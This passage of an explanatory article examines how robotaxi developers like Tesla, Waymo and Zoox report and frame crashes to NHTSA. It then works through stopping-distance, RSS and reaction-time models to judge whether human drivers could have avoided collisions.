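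Readers could infer some of this from the coded fields, since a car moving at 0 mph has probably not run into anybody, but they could not tell that remote operators were involved. In both cases the safety monitor had asked for help with a car that was stuck or lost, and a person elsewhere took over and crashed it. Before May 2026, each crash looked in the data like software steering into a fixed object. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* indicates that Tesla had not recorded a remote driver in the field for who was operating the car.

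That article concerns a third such crash, in May 2026, which Tesla did code as remote. Here the slant is in the wording. Tesla wrote that while the system "was being supported remotely", the car "entered a grassy slope", and that the operator, continuing "to recover the vehicle", made contact with a "hidden tree stump". A plainer version is that a Tesla operator drove the car off the road and into a stump. Tesla's text isn't false, but most of it reads as if the car were acting on its own, and calling the stump "hidden" excuses the operator.

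Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* quotes similar phrasing from the earlier narratives, in which a car "made contact with" a fence after an operator drove it up a curb. The phrase fits both a glancing touch and a direct hit, so the speed field is a better guide to how hard the car hit than the wording.

A report's narrative can also conflict with its coded fields. Tesla wrote that in a June 2026 crash in Austin, its car "came to a stop" behind an SUV, which then reversed into it. But Tesla coded its own car's movement as "Backing". The two entries may describe different moments, perhaps because the Tesla tried to back out of the way, or one of them may be a mistake.

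Electrek observes that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report ended in a collision, which is bound to be true because crash reports only cover collisions. Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators take over, so outsiders can't calculate how often these interventions end in a crash. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it does not drive its cars remotely. Its trained agents have a tool that can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 mph, but Waymo said it had never used this outside training.

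The 17 released narratives, which Tesla had been withholding, mostly made its software look better. A redacted narrative is therefore only weak evidence that the facts of a crash are bad for Tesla, though outsiders can't tell without seeing it.

### Two deaths on freeways

Tesla lifted its redactions only for robotaxis. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) finds that Tesla still withholds the narrative in about 99.9% of its reports on driver assistance, the Level 2 systems in ordinary Teslas. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Tesla accounts for roughly 85% of the industry's reports on these systems, so most of the federal record on driver assistance has no public narrative.

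At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. A semitrailer driver tried to avoid it but hit it from behind, pushing it into the side of another truck. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died at the scene. The Florida Highway Patrol did not say why the car had stopped, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *Deltona man killed when big rig strikes Tesla stopped on I-4* (2025).

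Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 was stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a Ford F-350 pickup hit it squarely from behind. That driver also died. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes the two cases together.

Early news coverage of both crashes did not mention driver assistance. Electrek linked the crashes to it by comparing police and press accounts with the details Tesla leaves public in its federal filings, such as the place, month, model and time. For the Florida crash, Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the time in the filing was within minutes of the one police gave. The road, the model and the death also matched, so a coincidence is unlikely.

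In both filings, Tesla recorded the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. It redacted the narrative, the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Lambert (2026) puts the system's involvement in the headline, *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*.

The filing may establish less than that headline does, because of the order's 30-second window. A car braking normally from 65 mph stops in about 10 seconds, so a driver could have switched the system off by braking, stopped the car himself and still left a record like this one if the truck arrived soon enough. If the car had already been stopped for a minute, the system was on while it stood still. Knowing how long the car had been stopped would largely settle the question, but that information isn't public, though it was for the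 Waymo on US 101.

Electrek suggests that in the Florida stop, the software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car. These explanations would lead to very different judgments about the design, but neither would excuse a truck driver who had time to see the car and wasn't looking. Police reported that the truck driver tried to avoid the car, but that alone doesn't show how much warning he had.

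On the public evidence, the stationary Teslas contributed to both crashes, and nobody outside the company can fairly assign fault for either. Tesla holds event-recorder and remote data for the Florida car and did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. The list of such cases is still growing, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

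### Reports that arrive months late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and the others over time. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

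In September 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with a list of more than 120 crash reports and asked when and how Tesla first heard of each crash. Tesla had given its source for some as an "Internal Data Process Review", and for others as a privacy request, an employee or the NTSB. In the NTSB cases, that federal agency knew about the crash before Tesla reported it to NHTSA.

Filing crash reports late can help a company even if it didn't plan the delay. By the time the reports arrive, other evidence, such as skid marks, shop camera footage and witnesses' memories, may be harder to get. Tesla's delay may well have been an honest technical failure, but until its reports arrived, counts of its crashes were too low and news stories left out the unreported ones. A recent month of crash data therefore deserves less trust than an old one.

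### Where the account begins

An account's starting point can change who seems to have been driving. In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA studied 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit emergency vehicles or road-maintenance trucks on highways. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact.

This finding has led some people to suspect that Tesla designed the system to shut off before impact so that the human would be driving when the car hit, but NHTSA did not find that it had. A system that shuts off when it runs into something it can't handle would produce the same pattern. In most of these crashes the car also sounded a collision warning just before impact, and in about half, automatic emergency braking activated.

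The handover still strongly affects how a reader sees the crash. An account that begins in the last second shows a human driving into a parked fire engine, while one that begins eight seconds before impact shows the software steering and the human doing nothing. Where video existed, the scene would have been visible for eight seconds on average. NHTSA had detailed records for 11 of the crashes. All of those drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact.

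The longer version reflects badly on both the driver and the design. NHTSA pointed out that a driver's misuse does not rule out a defect, particularly if the maker could have foreseen the misuse. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model equipped with Autopilot after the agency concluded that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed that investigation, describes 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it, by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of these, the car crashed less than five seconds later. A company could truthfully write that automatic steering was off at the time, even though the driver may have thought it was on.

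NHTSA's 30-second window keeps such crashes in the record, but it doesn't require developers to begin their narratives at any particular moment. In a separate investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, NHTSA told the company to supply timelines starting 30 seconds before each car's first violation, which is better than letting the developer choose the starting point. Even 30 seconds would be too short for a stop like the one on US 101, because the decision that put the car there came earlier.

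### Which crashes go into the count

A developer that publishes a crash rate must also decide what counts as a crash. Tesla's published figures for driving with and without Autopilot typically give the miles driven per "pyrotechnic deployment", meaning the firing of an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the device that lifts the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. These are also mainly the crashes that Tesla's cars report to the company automatically. NHTSA noted that only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment.

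Counting only crashes in which the car's own airbags open is a defensible measure of severe crashes, and using it for both human and automated driving at least applies one rule to both. It is a bad measure of what happens when a car brakes unexpectedly, because a car hit from behind often doesn't fire its airbags. In Waymo's data, airbags opened in at least one vehicle in 0.29 crashes per million miles, but in the Waymo itself in only 0.05. Counting only the Waymo's airbags would leave out about five in six of these crashes.

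Some crashes may never be counted. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's data link had not reported to the company. In its September 2025 letter, the agency mentioned allegations that customers had told Tesla of further crashes that Tesla had not passed on. In its October letter, it asked Tesla why it had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla had blamed that crash on a drunk driver, according to the headline of the news story NHTSA cited.

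NHTSA's question suggests how a company's judgment about fault can influence its decision about whether to report a crash. Whether a driver was drunk doesn't affect whether the order applies, and a company should decide whether to report before it considers whether its system was to blame. Tesla may have had a better reason for its decision, such as data showing that the system was off.

The developer's account can also affect the regulator's analysis. For 510 of the 956 Tesla crashes it reviewed, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, and it had video and logs for only some of those. Of the 956, it set aside 165 because it judged another vehicle to be at fault. That was reasonable in a study of Teslas that ran into things, but the 165 could easily include a Tesla that stopped without cause and was hit from behind.

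### Fault as advertising

In 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a quiet street in Texas and into a house, killing a woman inside. While police and NHTSA were still investigating, Tesla's vice president of AI software posted that the car had been going 73 mph and that the driver had manually overridden the self-driving system, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026). He seems to have been right, as federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down (Condon, *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, 2026).

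Tesla's claim held up when checked, so it would be unfair to call it spin, but the company is selective about which crashes it explains. It can read a car's data quickly and will publish the speed and the driver's inputs when they clear its software. For the two cars that stopped on freeways, it marked the account of what happened as a business secret. A reader who sees only the crashes a company chooses to explain will think that drivers nearly always override the system.

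Cruise made a broader claim in 2023, advertising that its driverless cars had been the "primary contributor" to far fewer collisions than human drivers would have been. NHTSA's form has no field for this, so somebody has to read about each crash and decide which party contributed most. The figure is only as reliable as those decisions. If a company's employees make them, or if outsiders make them from the company's narratives, the figure also omits whatever the narratives leave out.

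The "primary contributor" label works poorly when both sides contributed to a crash, even if the judge is honest and independent. If a robotaxi brakes for a plastic bag and a driver who was following too closely hits it, most people would call the driver the primary contributor. The statistics would then leave out the robotaxi's share of the fault, however often it brakes for bags. Similarly, a human driver knocked the woman down in the October 2023 crash, so a judge could call him the primary contributor to the collision, and the worst thing the robotaxi did would go uncounted.

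Waymo responds to this sort of criticism by publishing its driverless mileage and comparing its crash rates with those of human drivers, regardless of who was to blame. By that measure, it had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million miles through June 2026 than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also provides the NHTSA report numbers behind its figures, and its crash narratives are public, so sceptics can read the individual cases.

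Waymo still has to choose which crashes to include. It leaves out those in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. Its human benchmark covers only surface streets. Both choices make the comparison fairer, but together they exclude the pickup's fall from US 101. Crashes without contact were rare in Understanding AI's count, so leaving them out probably has little effect on the totals.

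Waymo also tells readers that companies must report every crash in which anyone alleges an injury. This has not been strictly true since the order changed in June 2025, though the missing cases are probably few.

Counting crashes regardless of fault shows that Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, which a "primary contributor" figure would hide. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections were 96% below the human benchmark (15 against an expected 404), but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below (88 against 169) and made up nearly half of all its injury crashes. The figures don't separate the Waymos that were hit from those that did the hitting, though Understanding AI's reading of the crash narratives suggests that nearly all were hit. The question of what the driver behind could have done matters most in these crashes.

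## Could the human have avoided the crash?

Whether a following driver could have stopped in time depends on the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how hard each braked and how quickly the driver reacted. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the reaction time is harder because it determines which reference driver the real one has to match.

### The distance needed to stop

A car that has to stop covers ground in two stages. It keeps its speed while the driver notices the danger and moves a foot to the brake, and then it slows down:

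stopping distance = vρ + v² / 2b

Here v is the car's speed in m/s, ρ is the driver's reaction time in seconds, and b is the braking rate in m/s². At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² travels 20 metres before slowing and another 15 metres before stopping.

On US 101, the Waymo was stopped about 30 metres past a stop sign. A driver who had obeyed the sign and then reached 15 mph would have needed about 14 metres to stop, or 16 metres if the wet road allowed braking of only 4 m/s². So if the SUV's driver had obeyed the sign, they could probably have stopped behind the Waymo and waited for a gap.

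A car in front that is still moving covers some ground while it brakes, so the follower needs less room. If the lead car's speed is u and its braking rate is B, then:

gap needed = vρ + v² / 2b − u² / 2B

Suppose a human driver is following 15 metres behind a robotaxi, both travelling at 13.4 m/s (about 30 mph), when the robotaxi brakes at 7 m/s². The robotaxi stops in 12.8 metres. The human reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 35.1 metres to stop. The 22-metre difference is more than the 15-metre gap, so the human hits the robotaxi, at about 21 mph. A faster reaction by the human or gentler braking by the robotaxi would change the result.

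| Human's reaction | Robotaxi's braking | Gap needed | Result with a 15 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 22.2 m | Crash at about 21 mph |
| 0.9 s | 7 m/s² | 14.2 m | Stops 0.8 m short |
| 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 12.6 m | Stops 2.4 m short |

The human could have prevented this crash by reacting within 0.96 seconds, or by following 1.7 seconds behind instead of 1.1. The robotaxi could have prevented it by braking at no more than about 4.5 m/s², assuming nothing in the road required harder braking. Since either could have prevented the crash alone, whether a party could have avoided it doesn't show which was at fault.

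### A formula for responsibility

Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, built a theory of responsibility on the same arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They offered it as a mathematical reading of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their safe distance between two cars going the same way is:

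d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

The speeds v and u and the reaction time ρ mean the same as before. The new term, a, is the most the follower might accelerate before reacting. In RSS, b is the least braking the follower must then apply, and B is the hardest braking the follower has to expect from the lead car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. When a is zero, this is the earlier formula. If the human in the example might have been speeding up at 2 m/s² when the robotaxi braked, the safe distance rises from 22 metres to 32.

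When the gap falls below d, the follower may accelerate at no more than a during the reaction time and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again, while the lead car must not brake harder than B. A car that breaks its rule is responsible for the crash that follows.

In the example, with B set at 7 m/s², the safe distance was 22 metres and the human was 15 metres back. A driver who is too close has to slow down, so the human had broken the rule before the robotaxi braked. The robotaxi didn't break the rules, because it didn't brake harder than B. The human is therefore responsible for the whole crash. It makes no difference whether the robotaxi braked for a child, a plastic bag or nothing at all, because the formula doesn't include the reason for braking.

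Assuming a quicker human doesn't change this. If ρ is 0.9 seconds, 15 metres is a safe gap, but the human breaks the rule by taking 1.5 seconds to brake. The robotaxi becomes responsible only if B is below 7. Both cars break the rule if B is 6, but if B is 4, the gap was safe and the robotaxi alone is responsible.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose these values. A higher B protects against harder braking but makes everyone drive more defensively, and an infinite B would require drivers to treat every moving car ahead as if it were stationary. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as a social one, because it depends on what a society accepts. Choosing B is also a social decision, about how much sudden braking by the car in front drivers should have to allow for.

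There are good reasons for this rule. A car braking for a child looks much the same from behind as a car braking for a bag, so a driver has to leave enough room in either case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the lead car to speed up when someone closes in fast from behind, but rejected the idea because it could contradict the duty to brake for whatever is ahead. If everyone followed their rule, no car would hit another from behind. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that RSS is safe and optimal for one car following another.

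Many drivers don't keep the following distance that RSS requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remarked that, at 30 m/s on a highway, people commonly follow at much less than 45 metres, or 1.5 seconds. Such drivers are in breach for much of the journey, and they are responsible if they crash because the car ahead does something odd. Under RSS, a robotaxi that braked at 6.9 m/s² for every shadow would not be at fault. One stated aim of RSS was to avoid overly defensive driving that confuses humans and blocks traffic, but its designers treated such driving as impractical, not as a breach of duty.

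RSS softens this with another rule, that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so, even if the other party is in the wrong. Read strictly, the rule requires a robotaxi that has braked for a bag to release its brakes if it can detect that the car behind isn't slowing and the road ahead is clear. If it kept braking, it would share the responsibility. But only someone with the robotaxi's data could show that it could have avoided the crash.

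RSS also doesn't clearly assign responsibility in some crashes with stationary cars. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car swerves round a stopped vehicle at the last moment, and the driver behind, who had kept a proper distance, hits the stopped vehicle. That driver was entitled to assume that the swerving car was keeping its own distance, and the swerving car wasn't in the collision. A robotaxi that stops in a live lane could easily be the stopped vehicle.

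### Reaction time as a response to surprise

The example depends heavily on the difference between 1.5 and 0.9 seconds. In an influential 2000 paper, Marc Green proposed standard reaction times of about 0.7 seconds for events a driver expects, 1.25 seconds for common signals such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for sudden intrusions. Engström, Liu and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, argued in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that no fixed figure can be right. The journal *Accident Analysis & Prevention* published their work in 2024.

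Their first objection was that drivers react faster when a situation is more urgent. In earlier experiments with a braking lead car, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars when the lead car braked explained 88% of the variation. Their second objection was that outside a laboratory it is often unclear when to start timing the reaction. A driver approaching a tollbooth sees it long before there is any reason to brake, so timing the reaction from first sight would make no sense.

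Engström and colleagues start the clock at the first surprising evidence, meaning the first thing the driver could see that contradicts what they expected. In a rear-end conflict this is usually a brake light that the driver had no reason to expect. They stop a second clock when the lead car's image is growing in the driver's eye at 0.05 radians per second, which they take as the point at which the driver can be certain that the gap is closing. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. They then fitted a straight line to real events:

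reaction time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The events came from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans. The researchers started with a sample of 60 rear-end crashes and near crashes. They excluded drivers who looked away, were drowsy or never responded, along with a few unusable recordings, which left 36 events. The line fits loosely, with a correlation of 0.55, but it also predicted average reaction times in four simulator experiments reasonably well, explaining 62% of the variation.

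In the worked example, if the robotaxi is 1.8 metres wide, its image reaches the threshold growth rate about 0.7 seconds after it starts braking at 7 m/s². The formula then gives a reaction time of 0.96 seconds, which is also the longest reaction that avoids the crash, so an attentive driver 15 metres back would be about as likely to hit the robotaxi as to miss it. In the simulator experiment closest to this case, ten drivers averaged 1.04 seconds, and a driver that slow would have hit the robotaxi at about 8 mph. A driver with Green's 1.25-second reaction time could not avoid the crash at that gap.

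If the robotaxi brakes at 4 m/s², the situation develops more slowly, and the predicted reaction time rises to about 1.15 seconds. But the driver has 1.7 seconds to react, so an attentive driver should stop comfortably.

Surprise helps explain how a cautious car can contribute to a crash without braking harder than people do. Under the researchers' guidelines, brake lights are surprising on an open road with nothing ahead, but not when the lead car is approaching a visible queue or junction, where the following driver may already be slowing. When a robotaxi stops for something only its sensors can detect, the driver behind has no chance to prepare. Expectations also depend on experience. Engström and colleagues suggested that American and French drivers might expect different things in the same situation, and people who often drive behind Waymos may likewise learn to leave more room.

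The researchers acknowledged the method's limits. Two people marked the starting moment of each event by hand from video and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 seconds or more. At 30 mph, a car travels 4 metres in 0.3 seconds, which is enough to determine whether the crash in the example happens. The model also assumes a single emergency response, so it leaves out drivers who ease off the accelerator or pay closer attention because of an early cue, which is a large part of careful driving.

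### The always-attentive driver and the careful one

Waymo uses this reaction model in a reference driver it calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". This driver is never sleepy or drunk and always looks at the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) describes it as a driver that "simply does not exist in the human population".

Waymo tested its software against NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided 75% of the crashes and NIEON avoided 62.5%. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) counted 16 conflicts in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, so the software avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. They also estimated that the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. All four researchers worked at Waymo. The software did better than a demanding benchmark, but 16 cases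 are too few to establish by how much.

In those simulations, Waymo's software was responding to somebody else's dangerous move. When a Waymo brakes and someone hits it from behind, the human is the one responding, so NIEON has to stand in for the human. NIEON is a very strict standard for a person. If even NIEON would have crashed, the human probably couldn't have avoided it. But an ordinary careful driver who had glanced at a mirror might have crashed even where NIEON would have stopped.

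A developer can also adjust the benchmark. Waymo sets how strict its test is by choosing NIEON's response time, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022). It uses a larger starting value, and so a slower reference driver, for conflicts with vehicles than for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. This is not improper, and the researchers tied the settings to an acceptable level of risk. But a statement that an attentive human would have crashed means little unless the reader knows the settings.

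Regulators also use a reference driver. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, compares them with a "competent and careful" human driver. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* interprets "careful" as perceiving a risk in time. This standard sounds closer to the ordinary legal idea of a reasonable driver than NIEON does, but someone still has to choose a number for "in time."

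Published criticism of reference drivers covers both when they respond and how. Engström and colleagues showed that a fixed reaction time is too long for sudden events and too short for gradual ones. Judging people against a fixed time would therefore excuse some who could have reacted and condemn some who couldn't. The survey singled out NIEON as a pioneering model because it covers steering as well as braking. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, pointed out that experiments had mostly measured when people respond, and less often which manoeuvre they choose. They studied that choice in a driving simulator. The choice mattered on US 101, where the SUV's driver steered round the obstacle and hit a truck. We can use a stopping-distance formula to work out that the driver could have braked, but not how many attentive people would have steered.

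### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo publicly used the same kind of comparison after its car hit a child in January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned onto the next street. Five cars were queued at a stop sign on the other side. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

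Waymo said its car was traveling below 6 mph at contact and that a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, in a statement quoted in School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student*. A lower impact speed matters a great deal to a child, and the claim is plausible, since software doesn't have to move a foot to a pedal. But if both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the one who hits her at 14 mph started braking only about a quarter of a second after the one who hits her at 6 mph. That gap is smaller than the 0.3 seconds Waymo's researchers allowed between two annotators' estimates of the starting moment before they discussed it.

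Waymo's figures also show how much the speed before braking mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs the same distance to slow from 17 mph to 6 as to stop from just under 16 mph. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph when the girl appeared, and had reacted as fast and braked as hard, it would have stopped just short of her. The 15 mph limit had ended 40 feet earlier. Similarly, the attentive human in Waymo's comparison would have stopped in time from about 10 mph. A parent who knows the street might well drive past a queue of cars outside a school at that speed.

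Waymo's comparison assumes the human is driving at the same speed as the Waymo, 17 mph, and starts when the girl comes into view. It therefore tests how fast a driver reacts. The more important question is whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph, and the reaction model can't be used to answer it because it doesn't include slowing down before the girl appears.

As on US 101, whether a crash counts as avoidable can depend entirely on the starting moment chosen. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of driving software, puts obstacles in a car's path at different times before the car would reach them. With half a second's notice, even hard braking could not have prevented a collision in 22% of all the test cases in one dataset and 28% in another. There were no such cases at any of the longer notice times tested.

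Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation into the earlier period to find out whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The agency described the girl as running out from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, described a queue at a stop sign. Children often get out of cars queuing at a school, so NTSB's version makes the danger look easier to foresee.

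The NTSB has not determined whether a human could have avoided the crash. Its account, published in March 2026, was still preliminary in September and gave no impact speed, comparison with a human driver, or probable cause. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* says investigators found that the car braked heavily and that nothing suggested it was speeding. NTSB's own page states only that the car braked, its speed, and the speed limit. The 6 mph and 14 mph figures still come only from Waymo.

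Waymo looks better when compared with typical drivers. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco programme on autonomous vehicles, said that Waymos keep to the speed limit while many people speed in school zones, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. He may well be right, but a car that is safer than a typical driver can still do worse than a careful driver would have.

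Waymo owns the reaction model and the sensor data, and it chose the moment from which to time the human's reaction. Its claim is reasonable evidence that its software braked sooner than a person would have from the same speed and place, but not that the speed was right. Outsiders can't check whether the software braked sooner unless they know that moment, the reaction time Waymo gave the human and the braking it assumed.

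When a developer writes that the driver behind had plenty of time to stop, a reader needs the distance between the cars, both speeds, the robotaxi's braking rate and the moment the braking became visible to check the claim. NHTSA's form has no field for the distance or the braking rate. This hardly matters if the robotaxi had been waiting at a red light, because any attentive driver with a clear view could have stopped. If the robotaxi was moving or had only just stopped, usually only the developer could calculate whether the driver had time to stop.

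## Was the machine's caution justified?

Mobileye's responsibility formula does not depend on why the car in front braked. But the reason matters in judging whether the developer should have built a car that brakes like that, because stopping for a reflection, unlike stopping for a toddler, protects nobody.

### The case for a cautious car

Early braking reduces harm even when it doesn't prevent a crash. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second slows from 30 mph to about 14 mph and loses more than three quarters of its kinetic energy. Anyone it then hits is much more likely to avoid serious injury.

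Robotaxis also rarely run into the car ahead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes that all operators of automated cars reported to NHTSA with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In human rear-end crashes there is one striking vehicle for each struck one, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars, in crashes with an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, the ratio was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means about eight robotaxis were hit from behind for each one that hit the car ahead. Most of the cars were Waymos. Without them the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from zero to 0.45. Caution may not be the only reason for the low ratio, because software is also never distracted by a phone.

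Caution also leaves room for mistakes in detection. A car's sensors often produce a shape that is probably nothing, and the software has to choose before it can be sure. The choice can be written as a rule, which is to brake when

p × H > q × h

Braking hard is justified when the chance that the hazard is real, multiplied by the harm of not braking for it, is greater than the chance that braking makes someone hit the car from behind, multiplied by the harm of that crash. Suppose that hitting a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as a dented bumper, and that one hard stop in 100 leads to a dented bumper. Braking then makes sense if the chance of a real pedestrian is more than one in 10,000. A car that follows this rule well will make most of its hard stops for hazards that aren't there.

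The last argument is that the driver behind has a duty to keep enough distance to stop. If robotaxis had to brake less because people tailgate, pedestrians would be in more danger.

### The case against

The same rule gives a very different answer when a motorcyclist is close behind. If the rear-end crash is half as bad as hitting a pedestrian, and the chance of it is one in five, the car should brake hard only if the chance of a real pedestrian is above one in ten, which is 1,000 times the earlier threshold. A car that brakes just as readily with a motorcyclist behind it shifts risk onto the motorcyclist to protect pedestrians who may not be there.

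The duty to keep a distance settles much of the question of fault, but it doesn't make the people behind any safer. Developers know that many drivers follow too closely, so they can design cars to allow for it. Often a car can avoid the dilemma by slowing earlier and more gently, which gives the driver behind time to respond.

A stopped car can be a hazard. Each driver who comes up behind it in a live lane has to notice it and then brake or find a gap, so the risk of a crash grows with every vehicle that arrives. On US 101, four drivers avoided the stopped car before another hit it.

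Extra caution can also add little safety. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars whose driving style they could adjust one setting at a time. Halving the car's speed limit cut its rate of at-fault collisions only from 3.7% to 3.6%. Its sharp accelerations, brakings and jolts rose from 0.62 to 4.83 per run, presumably because it kept braking to stay under the limit. When the researchers instead removed the penalty for closing in on the car ahead, at-fault collisions rose to 4.8%. In this simulator, keeping a gap improved safety much more than driving slowly did. Real streets have more pedestrians who step out without warning, so driving slowly probably helps more there.

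### Why the car stopped

A robotaxi may stop because there is a real hazard, because it has detected one that isn't there, or because it has reached the limits of what it can do. Each calls for judging the developer differently.

The dog in Phoenix was a real hazard, and many human drivers would have braked for it too. Waymo's report doesn't settle whether its car braked harder than it needed to. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar case. According to Understanding AI, one of its cars was in a left-turn lane when a car in the oncoming turn lane "accelerated abruptly". The Zoox braked, the vehicle behind hit it, and the test driver reported an injury. The oncoming car apparently never crossed into the Zoox's path, but nobody could have known that in time.

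A car can also stop in a bad place when it responds to a real road user. In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who entered against a red light, rode into the car's right side and went to hospital with minor injuries. Understanding AI suggested that the crash might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving. In another crash, a Zoox stopped in a crosswalk to yield to an oncoming driver turning left, and a scooterist crossing against the light swerved and hit its back corner. Both riders broke the rules, and yielding is normally right, but each car blocked the path the rider was about to use.

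False detections are harder to identify from outside. The Waymo that stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" may have been wrong about the vehicle, or may have detected a siren that the driver behind missed. Another Waymo started to move, stopped again and switched on its hazard lights before someone hit it from behind, and Waymo did not explain the stop in its report. Even a well-designed car will have some false detections, so a single one is weak evidence against the developer. The better evidence is how often they happen and how hard the car brakes for them, but only the developer has those figures.

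When a car stops because it has reached its limits, and not because of something on the road, the safety of the stop depends almost entirely on where it happens. Stopping in a parking bay is harmless, but the Waymos on US 101 and the Miami on-ramp stopped in the path of fast traffic. In Wuhan in April 2026, the robotaxi service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly, and its cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers don't all stop at the same moment, so comparing a robotaxi with one careful driver doesn't capture this risk.

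Staying still can do harm even after a crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stood on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot was not broken. The Cruise car in San Francisco had made the opposite mistake when it drove off with a woman underneath it. Neither stopping nor moving is safe by default, so the car has to detect what is under its wheels.

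### Zoox and the motorcyclists

In April 2024, Zoox was testing its software in Toyota Highlanders with safety drivers on board. Two motorcyclists ran into the backs of its cars within four days. Zoox (2025) described both crashes in the chronology it filed with a later recall.

In Las Vegas on 24 April, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, while the software "braked unnecessarily hard" for a bicyclist beside the car. In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly and moved from left to right behind the Zoox. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

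Zoox described the motorcyclists' riding first, as developers tend to, but it also said plainly that its own braking was unnecessary. The San Francisco stop is the stranger of the two. Braking is the wrong response to something catching up from behind because it closes the gap faster. The software was mistaken about where the danger was, more than it was cautious.

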